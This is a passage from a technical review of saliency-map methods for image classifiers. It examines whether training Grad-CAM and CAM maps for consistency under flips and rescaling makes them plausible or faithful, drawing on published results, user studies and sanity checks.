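If the box covers the top row of a 2 by 2 grid, the map (4, 2 / 2, 0) scores 6/8, or 75 per cent. A uniform map scores 50 per cent, the share of the picture the box covers. A map whose only bright cell is inside the box scores 100 per cent, because the score does not depend on how much of the object is highlighted.

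The method raised the score substantially on ImageNet, at some cost in accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Content Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 76.13 | 54.77 |
| ResNet50, contrastive | 74.60 | 71.75 |
| ResNet50, without negatives | 74.80 | 39.84 |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 69.76 | 54.47 |
| ResNet18, contrastive | 66.37 | 65.83 |
| ResNet18, without negatives | 67.00 | 44.08 |

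The version without negatives minimises the squared distance between the two normalised maps of each image. Its Content Heatmap score is about 15 points below ordinary training for ResNet50, and in the published examples the highlight spreads across the whole picture. Its accuracy is slightly higher than with negatives, so the collapse doesn't show in the accuracy figures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the score also fell without negatives, from 53.60 to 38.46, but there accuracy fell too, from 86.40 to 81.94. Pillai and colleagues don't give the score a perfectly uniform map would get on these pictures, so we can't tell how complete the collapse was.

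The contrastive method's gain extended to UnRel, a collection of photographs of unusual scenes such as a person riding a giraffe. Without further training, the ResNet50 scored 74.20, compared with 51.66 for the ordinary network, while accuracy fell from 40.66 to 38.25 per cent. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* reports a smaller gain on the same kind of measure in an independent test on brain scans. The share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11.17 to 18.01 per cent, so most of the highlight was still outside the tumour.

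### Choosing the weight of the loss

The benefit depends on λ, as this sweep with ResNet18 on ImageNet shows.

| λ | Accuracy | Content Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.76 | 54.47 |
| 0.01 | 66.97 | 56.18 |
| 0.1 | 66.90 | 61.97 |
| 0.5 | 65.14 | 66.19 |
| 1 | 66.37 | 65.83 |
| 2 | 65.89 | 52.60 |

With the contrastive loss weighted at λ = 2, the Content Heatmap score is lower than without that loss. Pillai and colleagues suggest that too large a weight applies the loss to noisy heatmaps. Using negative examples therefore does not guarantee well-placed maps.

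Most of the loss in accuracy appears as soon as λ rises from 0 to 0.01, and a hundredfold increase from there lowers accuracy by only another 0.6 points. So small a weight seems unlikely to have caused the whole drop. Pillai and colleagues' published code appears to use a ready-made pretrained network as the baseline in at least one test, so other differences in training may explain part of it. The method also slows training, because Grad-CAM is computed from gradients and training on the loss requires the gradients of those gradients. ResNet50 took about 100 hours to train this way, compared with 70 for ordinary training.

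### Similar classes and few examples

Accuracy rose with the contrastive loss on tasks that require telling similar classes apart. Pillai and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on birds, aircraft, cars or flowers. Each entry gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with the contrastive loss.

| Dataset | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images | Full training set |
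|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 13.7 → 15.8 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 66.4 → 68.4 | 80.1 → 81.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.7 → 8.0 | 25.7 → 26.9 | 41.4 → 42.9 | 83.7 → 85.7 |
| Cars-196 | 6.1 → 6.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 61.1 → 63.0 | 89.7 → 90.3 |
| VGG Flowers-102 | 52.1 → 53.3 | 85.6 → 85.8 | 93.2 → 93.4 | 96.1 → 96.2 |

These figures are more reliable than the ImageNet figures because they average 20 runs for the small training sets and three for the full sets. Pillai and colleagues think the negatives help by directing the classifier to the parts that distinguish one class from another. They did not repeat the ablation on these datasets, so the gains could come from the positive pairs alone.

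The Content Heatmap scores do not always support their explanation. On birds, the score rose in every setting, with the largest rise, from 61.39 to 73.86, at ten images per class. On cars, with five images per class, it fell from 64.08 to 62.13 even though accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Pillai and colleagues suspect that networks this inaccurate produce maps too noisy for the score to be reliable.

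The loss needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled pictures. When only 1 per cent of the ImageNet training images had labels and the rest were used for the contrastive loss alone, accuracy rose from 54.00 to 55.18 per cent. The Content Heatmap score hardly changed, from 46.08 to 46.76.

### Composite images

An earlier method by Pillai and Pirsiavash discourages spread-out maps in another way. It places a training image in a random cell of a 2 by 2 grid and fills the other three cells with images labelled with other classes. The target map for the grid is the network's map of the training image alone, placed in that image's cell, with zeros in the other three. The method scales the target map and the network's map of the grid to each sum to 1, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between them.

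A uniform map of the composite has a quarter of its weight in each cell, whereas the target has all its weight in one, so the loss is at least 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. But the target comes from the network's own map of the original image, which can itself be flat. If it is, a composite map that covers the original image evenly and stops at its border has a loss of zero. The method therefore penalises evidence taken from the other pictures but does not penalise a diffuse highlight within the right one.

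The results fit this reasoning. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the share of the map in the distractor cells fell from 21.48 to 7.43 per cent, while the Content Heatmap score rose only from 54.78 to 59.42. Accuracy fell from 76.13 to 74.40 per cent, slightly more than with the contrastive method. A ResNet18 improved much less on MS-COCO, where a picture usually contains several objects. Its distractor share fell from 29.27 to 28.35 per cent, and its Content Heatmap score rose from 29.15 to 29.95.

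The method has two practical drawbacks compared with the contrastive one. It needs labels to choose the distractors, and its composites do not look like the photographs the classifier will be used on.

### Training without negatives that did not collapse

Guo and colleagues used no negatives but reported maps that concentrated on more relevant regions. Their set-up differed in several ways from the one that collapsed.

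| | Two-branch training | Contrastive method without negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Maps compared | CAM maps of every label, including negative values | Grad-CAM map of the top class, negative values removed |
| Scale of the maps | Raw | Normalised |
| Starting point | Network already trained on ImageNet | Untrained network |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Labels per picture | Often several | One |
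| Transforms | One or two fixed ones | Random rescaling, cropping and flipping |
| Evidence about the maps | Raw loss and example pictures | Content Heatmap score |

Any of these differences might matter. A network that starts with well-localised features and learns slowly may align its maps before it flattens them. Random crops make the positive pair harder to match, because part of the object may leave the frame, and a uniform map avoids this difficulty. With raw maps, the network can also lower the loss by weakening them, whereas with normalised maps it has to change their shape. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations remain conjectures.

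The maps of Guo and colleagues may also have flattened to some extent without the examples showing it. One example is evidence against complete collapse, because uniform maps would have stayed consistent under both flips and rescaling. For the label "T-shirt", the network trained with flips had maps that followed flips well but rescaling less well, and the network trained with rescaling had maps that did not follow flips.

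In *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give stronger evidence that negatives are not always necessary. They wanted to outline objects using only image-level labels, so they extracted regions from CAM maps by thresholding and measured their overlap with the true outlines. A plain consistency loss on the CAM maps raised the overlap from 47.43 to 49.90 per cent. They chose the best threshold for each network, so the gain could not have come from merely strengthening or weakening the maps, or from a collapse to uniform maps.

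The maps did collapse when Wang and colleagues added a module that replaces each cell's value with a weighted average over cells with similar features. They first penalised differences between the two branches' averaged maps, and the network soon assigned every pixel in a picture to the same class. The module can satisfy such a loss by treating all cells as similar. They solved the problem by comparing each averaged map with the other branch's original CAM, and the module then raised the overlap to 55.08 per cent.

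### Measures that penalise uninformative maps

A consistency measure can include a safeguard against uninformative maps. The COSE score of Daroya and colleagues has a sensitivity half, so a map that never changes gets an overall score of 0. Jiao and colleagues instead penalise large regions. If the regions highlighted before and after a flip together cover more than two thirds of the picture, their measure multiplies the overlap by the share left uncovered. A region that fills the whole picture therefore scores 0, even though it matches its mirror image perfectly. Their training method also applies the consistency loss only to pictures whose highlighted region is small enough.

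Without such a safeguard, a measure can favour oversized regions. In one version of the pointing game, Jiao and colleagues count a hit whenever the highlighted region touches the object's box. Among the variants of their method, the one with the largest regions (80.78 per cent of the picture on average) had the best pointing score, 0.922, and the worst stability score, 0.05.

Jiao and colleagues used their stability measure to test the composite-image and contrastive methods on ViT-B/16. During training, they replaced Grad-CAM with a gradient method designed for transformers. They then judged the results with a separate method that searches for the regions the prediction needs. Stability stayed at 0.14 with the composite-image method and fell to 0.13 with the contrastive one. The highlighted regions grew from 55.0 per cent of the picture to 59.0 and 59.5 per cent respectively, even though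 both methods are meant to discourage diffuse maps.

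## Whether consistent maps fall on the object

A plausible map marks the region that people would mark. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing maps with annotated boxes or outlines, or by asking people directly. In the online study in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked whatever they considered relevant to a label, such as "convex mirror", in an artwork. They then ranked seven heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and six from other methods, by how well each matched the regions they had marked. Neither method measures what the classifier depends on, so a high score means only that the map looks right to people.

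Supporters of consistency training make two claims about plausibility: that maps which follow transforms settle on the regions relevant to the label, and that networks with such maps are better. Guo and colleagues offered evidence for both, since their training raised accuracy and their example maps looked better placed. But either claim could be true without the other.

### Segmentation and SEAM

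The strongest evidence for the first claim comes from weakly supervised semantic segmentation, in which a model learns to assign a class to every pixel from training labels that list only the objects in each picture. Most methods start from CAM maps and turn the highlighted regions into outlines.

Wang and colleagues point out that a correct segmentation must be equivariant, whereas a classifier's label only has to be invariant. When annotators have outlined every object, ordinary augmentation trains a network to be equivariant, because the software flips the outline along with the picture. Image-level labels include no outline to flip, so Wang and colleagues add a consistency loss in their method, the self-supervised equivariant attention mechanism (SEAM).

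An equivariant map can still give the wrong outline, as in the example of the fish and the hand, so only experiments can show whether the loss moves maps towards objects.

SEAM trains two branches, using a rescaled copy of each picture, and penalises absolute instead of squared differences between the CAM maps. It also refines both maps with the pixel correlation module, the averaging step described earlier, and penalises the difference between each refined map and the other branch's unrefined map. This second penalty, cross regularisation, is the one that prevents collapse.

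If ŷ_j is the CAM value at position j, the module's refined value at i is

y_i = Σ_j s_ij ŷ_j / Σ_j s_ij, where s_ij = max(0, cos(θ(x_i), θ(x_j))).

Here θ(x_i) is a learned summary of the image and earlier feature maps at position i. Suppose the values for "cow" are 0.9 on the cow's head, 0.2 on its body and 0.1 on the grass. If the head and body have a similarity of 0.8 and the grass resembles neither, the head becomes (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 1.8 = 0.59, the body becomes (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 1.8 = 0.51, and the grass stays at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the outlined region grows from the head to the whole cow.

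Wang and colleagues scored the maps on PASCAL VOC by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels inside both a region and the true outline, divided by the number inside either. The table gives the mean over all classes, in per cent. A conditional random field is a standard post-processing step that fits a region to the colour edges in the picture.

| Maps | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CAM | 47.43 |
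| Ordinary CAM, conditional random field | 52.40 |
| Consistency loss only | 49.90 |
| Consistency loss, correlation module, cross regularisation | 55.08 |
| The same, with the cross loss limited to the worst 20% of pixels | 55.41 |
| The same, with conditional random field | 56.83 |

Consistency alone improved the maps by 2.47 points, about half of what the conditional random field achieved without any retraining. The correlation module added 5.18 points. Part of that gain is due to the consistency losses, which are used to train the module, but the module also assumes that pixels which look alike belong to the same object.

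Other results suggest that consistency itself improves the overlap. When Wang and colleagues tested the networks on pictures at four sizes, from half to double, the overlap ranged from 40.17 to 47.51 per cent for ordinary CAM and only from 49.35 to 52.25 per cent for SEAM. Training the ordinary network on a wider range of sizes lowered its overlap to 46.72 per cent, so the extra sizes alone do not explain the gain. Replacing CAM with Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ did not help either (46.53 and 47.37 per cent).

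Requiring consistency under more transforms than rescaling barely improved the overlap at best. Adding flips raised it from 55.41 to 55.50 per cent, adding shifts lowered it to 55.23, and adding rotations of up to 20 degrees lowered it to 53.13. Wang and colleagues suggest that maps under these transforms are already too similar to provide much of a training signal. That could explain the lack of a gain but not the drop with rotation.

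Wang and colleagues then refined the maps with an earlier method, AffinityNet, and trained a segmentation network on the result. Its overlap on the validation pictures was 64.5 per cent, compared with 59.7 for their baseline. SEAM scored lower than AffinityNet's published results, which started from ordinary maps, on boats (40.4 per cent against 49.6) and trains (58.2 against 68.1). This may be because boats usually come with water and trains with rails, and a consistency loss cannot separate things that always move together. The paper does not discuss these two classes.

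In 2020, SEAM had the best result on the PASCAL VOC test set among methods using only image-level labels, but it no longer compares well with newer methods. On images of lung tissue, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *CVFC*, measured an overlap of 58.1 per cent for SEAM and 71.2 per cent for their own method, which requires the maps of different networks to agree, rather than the maps of transformed copies of an image. *Context Patch Fusion With Class Token Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still uses the same benchmarks, but work from that year has much richer sources of information about outlines. *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2026) and *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) both cite methods that rely on Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, or on models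 trained with captioned images.

### Part of the object or all of it

Wang and colleagues treat it as a fault when a map covers only the most distinctive part of an object. This is clearly right for segmentation but may be wrong for explanation, because a classifier can properly rely on a part. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, give the example of a rabbit, whose ears alone may be enough to identify it. If a network uses only the ears, a map of the whole rabbit is more plausible than a map of the ears but misrepresents what the network used.

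The correlation module can produce this kind of error. In the cow example, it raised the map's value for "cow" on the body from 0.2 to 0.51 because the body looks like the head. The refined map outlines the cow better but explains the classifier less faithfully, because SEAM computes its class scores only from the unrefined maps.

The common measures of plausibility also differ on how much of the object a map should cover. Suppose an object fills 8 of 16 cells, and each of two maps highlights some of the cells evenly.

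| Highlight | Content Heatmap score | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells of the object | 100% | 25% |
| The whole object and 2 background cells | 80% | 80% |

The contrastive method's gains in Content Heatmap score and SEAM's gains in overlap are therefore different kinds of improvement. Pillai and colleagues welcomed a map that had shrunk to a woodpecker's head, which Wang and colleagues would have considered incomplete. Both methods penalise inconsistency, so consistency alone can't show whether a map of the head or of the whole bird is the better explanation.

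Trivedy and colleagues instead change the classifier so that it uses the whole object. They train a vision transformer with a loss that encourages each patch of an object to attend to other patches of the same class rather than to the background. The loss acts on the transformer's attention weights, not on an attention map. They report better classification and greater robustness to changed backgrounds. If the network learns to use the object's overall shape, a map of the whole object becomes the right explanation. But the method needs object outlines during training, or a model such as Segment Anything to produce them, whereas consistency training needs neither.

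### When the evidence is in the background

In another of Trivedy and colleagues' examples, every fox in the training set stands in a forest, so a network may learn to detect the forest and fail to recognise a fox on a street. A good explanation of that network would highlight the trees it relies on.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with an experiment that adds a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every training picture of a car, but never to pictures of cats. On test pictures with the marker, the peak of the Grad-CAM map always fell on that corner. On pictures without it, the peak still fell there 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a plain gradient map.

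These maps would score very low on any measure of overlap with the car, yet they would alert a developer to the fault. A training method that moved the highlight onto the car while the network still relied on the corner would make the maps more plausible but hide the fault. A flip-consistency loss does not push the highlight towards the car, because the marker flips with the picture and a map that follows it is already consistent.

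### Well-placed maps and accurate networks

The second claim, that well-placed maps indicate better networks, has only loose support. In *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to keep their maps stable under adversarial noise, slight pixel changes computed to mislead the network. The noise doesn't move anything in the picture, so this stability is not equivariance. They added the noise mainly outside the highlighted region and computed a second map. If the map or the prediction changed, they gave the original picture more weight in the next round of training.

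They also tested hard negative mining, which gives more weight to pictures that are difficult for the network and does not use the maps. The table gives accuracy on PASCAL VOC and the overlap of Grad-CAM maps with the true outlines, averaged over three runs.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 45.72% | 9.38% |
| ResNet-50, hard negative mining | 44.89% | 11.98% |
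| ResNet-50, weighting by consistency | 46.41% | 12.85% |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 53.31% | 19.67% |
| MobileNetV2, hard negative mining | 53.69% | 19.71% |
| MobileNetV2, weighting by consistency | 55.80% | 19.90% |

Weighting by consistency improved both accuracy and the maps' fit to the objects on both networks. But hard negative mining moved ResNet-50's maps closer to the objects while its accuracy fell, and MobileNetV2 gained 2.5 points of accuracy with almost no change in its maps. On ImageNet, the contrastive method also made maps more plausible and the classifier less accurate.

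In a more practical version of the claim, a badly placed map might be a warning to the user that this particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on a total of 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by dividing the share of it that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied.

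For DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect positive findings. The next table shows how well two signals separated correct from incorrect positive findings. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence means the distance between the network's score and its threshold for a positive finding.

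| Test site | Placement of the map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Placement was informative in Hanoi, but combining it with confidence did not improve error detection there. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, those with well-placed maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. An error detector fitted at NIH therefore gave placement a negative weight, which made the detector worse in Hanoi. For both networks and all sites, the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding placement to a detector fitted at NIH.

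Chapagai and colleagues averaged the map of each X-ray with the turned-back map of its mirror image, which guarantees equivariance under that flip. A network trained for consistency, rather than one whose maps are averaged, might do better. Still, the result shows that perfectly flip-consistent maps can fall on the right part of the body as readily for wrong findings as for right ones. The whole chest is also a coarse target, since a false pneumonia should lie within it just as a real one does. On a more precise test, the Grad-CAM peak with DenseNet-121 fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 per cent of findings, while other radiologists pointed inside it for 88.8 per cent.

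### What people prefer

People do tend to prefer the maps of networks trained for stability. Wu and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two heatmaps of the same picture in random order, one from an ordinary network and one from a network trained with their method. The workers chose the more informative map or declared no substantial difference. At least five workers judged each pair, the majority decided, and each test used 100 pictures. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

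| Network and dataset | New map better | No difference | New map worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC | 59% | 30% | 11% |

The workers had seen examples of better and worse heatmaps beforehand, which may have taught them what to prefer. Their judgments also did not always match overlap with the object. Hard negative mining had raised ResNet-50's overlap on PASCAL VOC, but workers rated the Grad-CAM maps from the network trained this way better than the ordinary network's for 38 per cent of pictures and worse for 41 per cent.

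People who prefer a model's map can also trust that model more, even when it is less accurate. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, a network trained to resist adversarial noise, and a noise-resistant network that also smoothed its feature maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how much the explanation made them trust the classification, giving averages of 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. On CIFAR-10, one of the two sources of the pictures, the networks' accuracies were 90.9, 80.5 and 80.8 per cent. The noise-resistant networks withstood attacks far better, but the students were rating their trust in the classification of the picture they saw.

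### Whether heatmaps help people find errors

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured what people can do with explanations instead of whether they like them. They ran 19 studies with a total of 950 Mechanical Turk participants, testing Grad-CAM and three other methods on ordinary photographs and pictures of birds. Participants did not see the class names, so in most of the studies they had to rely on the explanations.

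In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions are right, their judgments are correct 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8 per cent of the right predictions and 55.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

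In the second task, participants saw maps for four candidate classes and had to pick the true class. On birds, they picked correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25 per cent. When the network was wrong, 53.6 per cent could tell which class it had chosen. The maps helped people identify the network's prediction but did not help them notice that it was mistaken.

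Kim and colleagues also compared participants' confidence with three measures of how well the maps were placed, and found almost no correlation. This counts against the idea that better-placed maps would lead to better decisions, though the study did not include networks trained for consistency. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales. That criticism concerns methods that explain a prediction by comparison with training images, and it hardly applies when people choose between four heatmaps.

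Heatmaps have not helped much with hidden cues either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned only half of the groups about possible cues. The explanations tested included SmoothGrad, a heatmap that averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. The table gives median ratings.

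| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The heatmap made people somewhat more doubtful about the flawed classifier, but their ratings moved only to the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may still reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

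A map can also highlight a cue that the network does not rely on. Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag to dog pictures and compared networks' gradient maps with a map of the tag alone. The resemblance was closer for a network that did not rely on the tag (SSIM 0.76) than for one that did (0.71). On X-rays of hands and knees, the order was reversed. The researchers advise using heatmaps only to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, by computing maps for pictures that contain the cue and for the class it is thought to indicate.

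## Why consistency and faithfulness come apart

A faithful map marks the parts of an image on which the classifier's score depends. There are two common ways to say what "depends" means. One is removal. Let f(I) be the score for a label, and let I∖S be the image I with the region S replaced by something neutral, such as black. The score depends on S to the extent that it drops:

Δ(I, S) = f(I) − f(I∖S).

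Under one definition, a map is faithful if the regions it ranks highest are those whose removal lowers the classifier's score most. Under the other, the score is split into contributions that add up to it, as in CAM, and a map is faithful if it shows these contributions.

Measuring a region's importance by removing it can give a different result from dividing the score among regions. Suppose a network gives a bicycle score of 1 whenever it finds at least one wheel. If the image shows two wheels, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers it to 0. Dividing the score might give each wheel 0.5. Neither description is wrong, but a map with one number per region can't show that either wheel is enough.

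### Removing pixels

Pixel flipping applies the first definition directly. Tětková and Hansen blackened the pixels of each photograph in order of their value in the map, starting with the highest. If p(q) is the probability of the correct class once a share q of the pixels is black, their score is the average of 1 − p(q)/p(0) over the first 20 per cent of the pixels. A high score means that the network relied on the pixels that the map ranked highest. For example, if the probability fell linearly from 0.9 to 0.36 over that range, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.4 and the score would be 0.3. Blackening pixels in random order gives a baseline.

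The deletion score works similarly but usually continues until the whole image is gone. It measures the area under the probability curve, so low values are good. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the order the map ranks them, so high values are good. Both are worth computing because their results can differ. In the bicycle example, deleting the top-ranked wheel has no effect, while restoring it brings back the full class score.

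The main objection is that a photograph sprinkled with black pixels is unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because the picture has become strange rather than because it has lost the evidence. The result also depends on what replaces the pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept both points but still defend the approach because it tests a map against the trained network that people will use.

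They also reduced the first problem by taking the 30 patches with the highest average map values in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and replacing them with the same patches from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but roughly preserves colour, so the altered picture looks less odd. It doesn't address the second problem, because it is also an arbitrary choice of replacement.

### Randomising the weights

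Another kind of test keeps the image fixed and changes the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, working from the output back to the first layer. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, they did this in 17 stages and computed new maps after each. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same even after every layer had become random.

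For other methods, the result depends on how similarity is measured. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed high. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear when measured by SSIM, because its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

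In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

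Binder and colleagues object that the size of the change is a poor measure of quality, because random noise scores best. SSIM is the product of two fractions, one of which has the covariance of the two maps in its numerator. If the maps are independent noise, their covariance and the SSIM are both about zero, which counts as an ideal result. Gradient maps are grainy, which may explain part of their success in the test.

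A faithful map may also rightly stay similar after the upper layers are randomised, because those layers still receive their input from trained lower ones. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the score cannot depend on the lake, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly activated features also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and both groups pass through random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the total contribution of the larger activations is positive, that of the smaller ones exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time, according to a formula from Binder and colleagues.

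Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. The maps barely changed, which was correct because the network itself had barely changed.

The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. A method that responds to the network should highlight that object for the trained network and not for a random one. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass this version. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

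Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check, since a map that never responds to the weights cannot explain what they do, but they reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. Passing also does not prove that a method is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between its maps before and after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would have produced the same low correlation.

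### Exact on the grid, not on the pixels

None of these tests are needed to show that CAM is faithful at the level of its own grid. The label's score is the average of the map plus the bias, so each cell contributes its value divided by the number of cells. Removing a cell by setting all its features to zero lowers the score by exactly that amount, so CAM satisfies both definitions of faithfulness.

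Users look at the enlarged map, however, and take a bright cell to mean that the pixels beneath it matter. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows how far this can mislead. It describes an altered VGG16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, the lower 9 of which are permanently disconnected from the rest of the network. The five connected rows of cells lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but they draw on pixels as far down as row 170. Only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the picture, therefore cannot affect the output, although the disconnected cells cover the lower 64 per cent.

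A cell's value can thus come from something 90 pixels away from the place the cell appears to mark. In the last layer of ResNet50, the distance can be even greater. The collapsed maps described earlier are the extreme case. The uniform map (1, 1 / 1, 1) accounts exactly for a score of 1 but doesn't show which pixels produced it. In practice, a cell often responds most to what is near its centre, which is why CAM can locate objects at all, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

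Grad-CAM can be wrong even on the grid if the network lacks the CAM layout. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the step that averages the gradients over each feature map. Some networks give every cell its own weight, so the same feature may count in one place and not in another. Averaging discards this information. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient, as Pillai and Pirsiavash also do:

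M_j(m,n) = Σ_k [∂s_j / ∂F_k(m,n)] · F_k(m,n).

For example, a network might have one feature map on a 2 by 2 grid and an output layer that gives both upper cells a weight of 2 and both lower cells a weight of 0. The gradients are then (2, 2 / 0, 0), and their average is 1.

| | Original image | Flipped image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1, 0 / 0, 3 | 0, 1 / 3, 0 |
| Label score | 2 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 2, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 2 / 0, 0 |
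| Grad-CAM | 1, 0 / 0, 3 | 0, 1 / 3, 0 |

The whole score comes from the top row, as HiResCAM shows. Grad-CAM puts its peak in the bottom row, which contributes nothing.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows the exact contributions whenever the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolution and ends there. On networks with the CAM layout, such as ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, so the criticism does not apply to Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet50. For networks with several layers after the last convolution, such as VGG16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show the exact contributions. Where HiResCAM's guarantee does hold, it covers the cells of the grid and not the pixels, as with CAM.

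The problem persists after training. The trained half-blind VGG network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of ImageNet images, but Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the picture that could not affect the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that most later variants, including Grad-CAM++ but not HiResCAM, also apply a single weight to each whole feature map. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, which check whether a map responds to the network's weights but not whether it marks the right places.

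People nevertheless tend to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's more faithful ones. Draelos and Carin showed Mechanical Turk workers 250 pairs of maps from a modified ResNet-34 without average pooling. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For "dog", they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 26 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, at 31.8 against 29.1 per cent. In chest scans, the same spread could mislead a doctor. Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

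### From invariance to consistency

The case for using consistency as a test of explanations rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The classifier is exactly invariant under the transform T. That is, f(T(I)) = f(I) for every image I, including images with parts covered.
2. The map is faithful: it shows how much the score drops when one covers each region.
3. T only rearranges pixels, and the covering looks the same after T. Flips and quarter turns with a black covering satisfy this.

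It follows that the map is equivariant. Covering a region and then flipping the picture gives the same result as flipping the picture and then covering the flipped region, so T(I)∖T(S) = T(I∖S). Therefore

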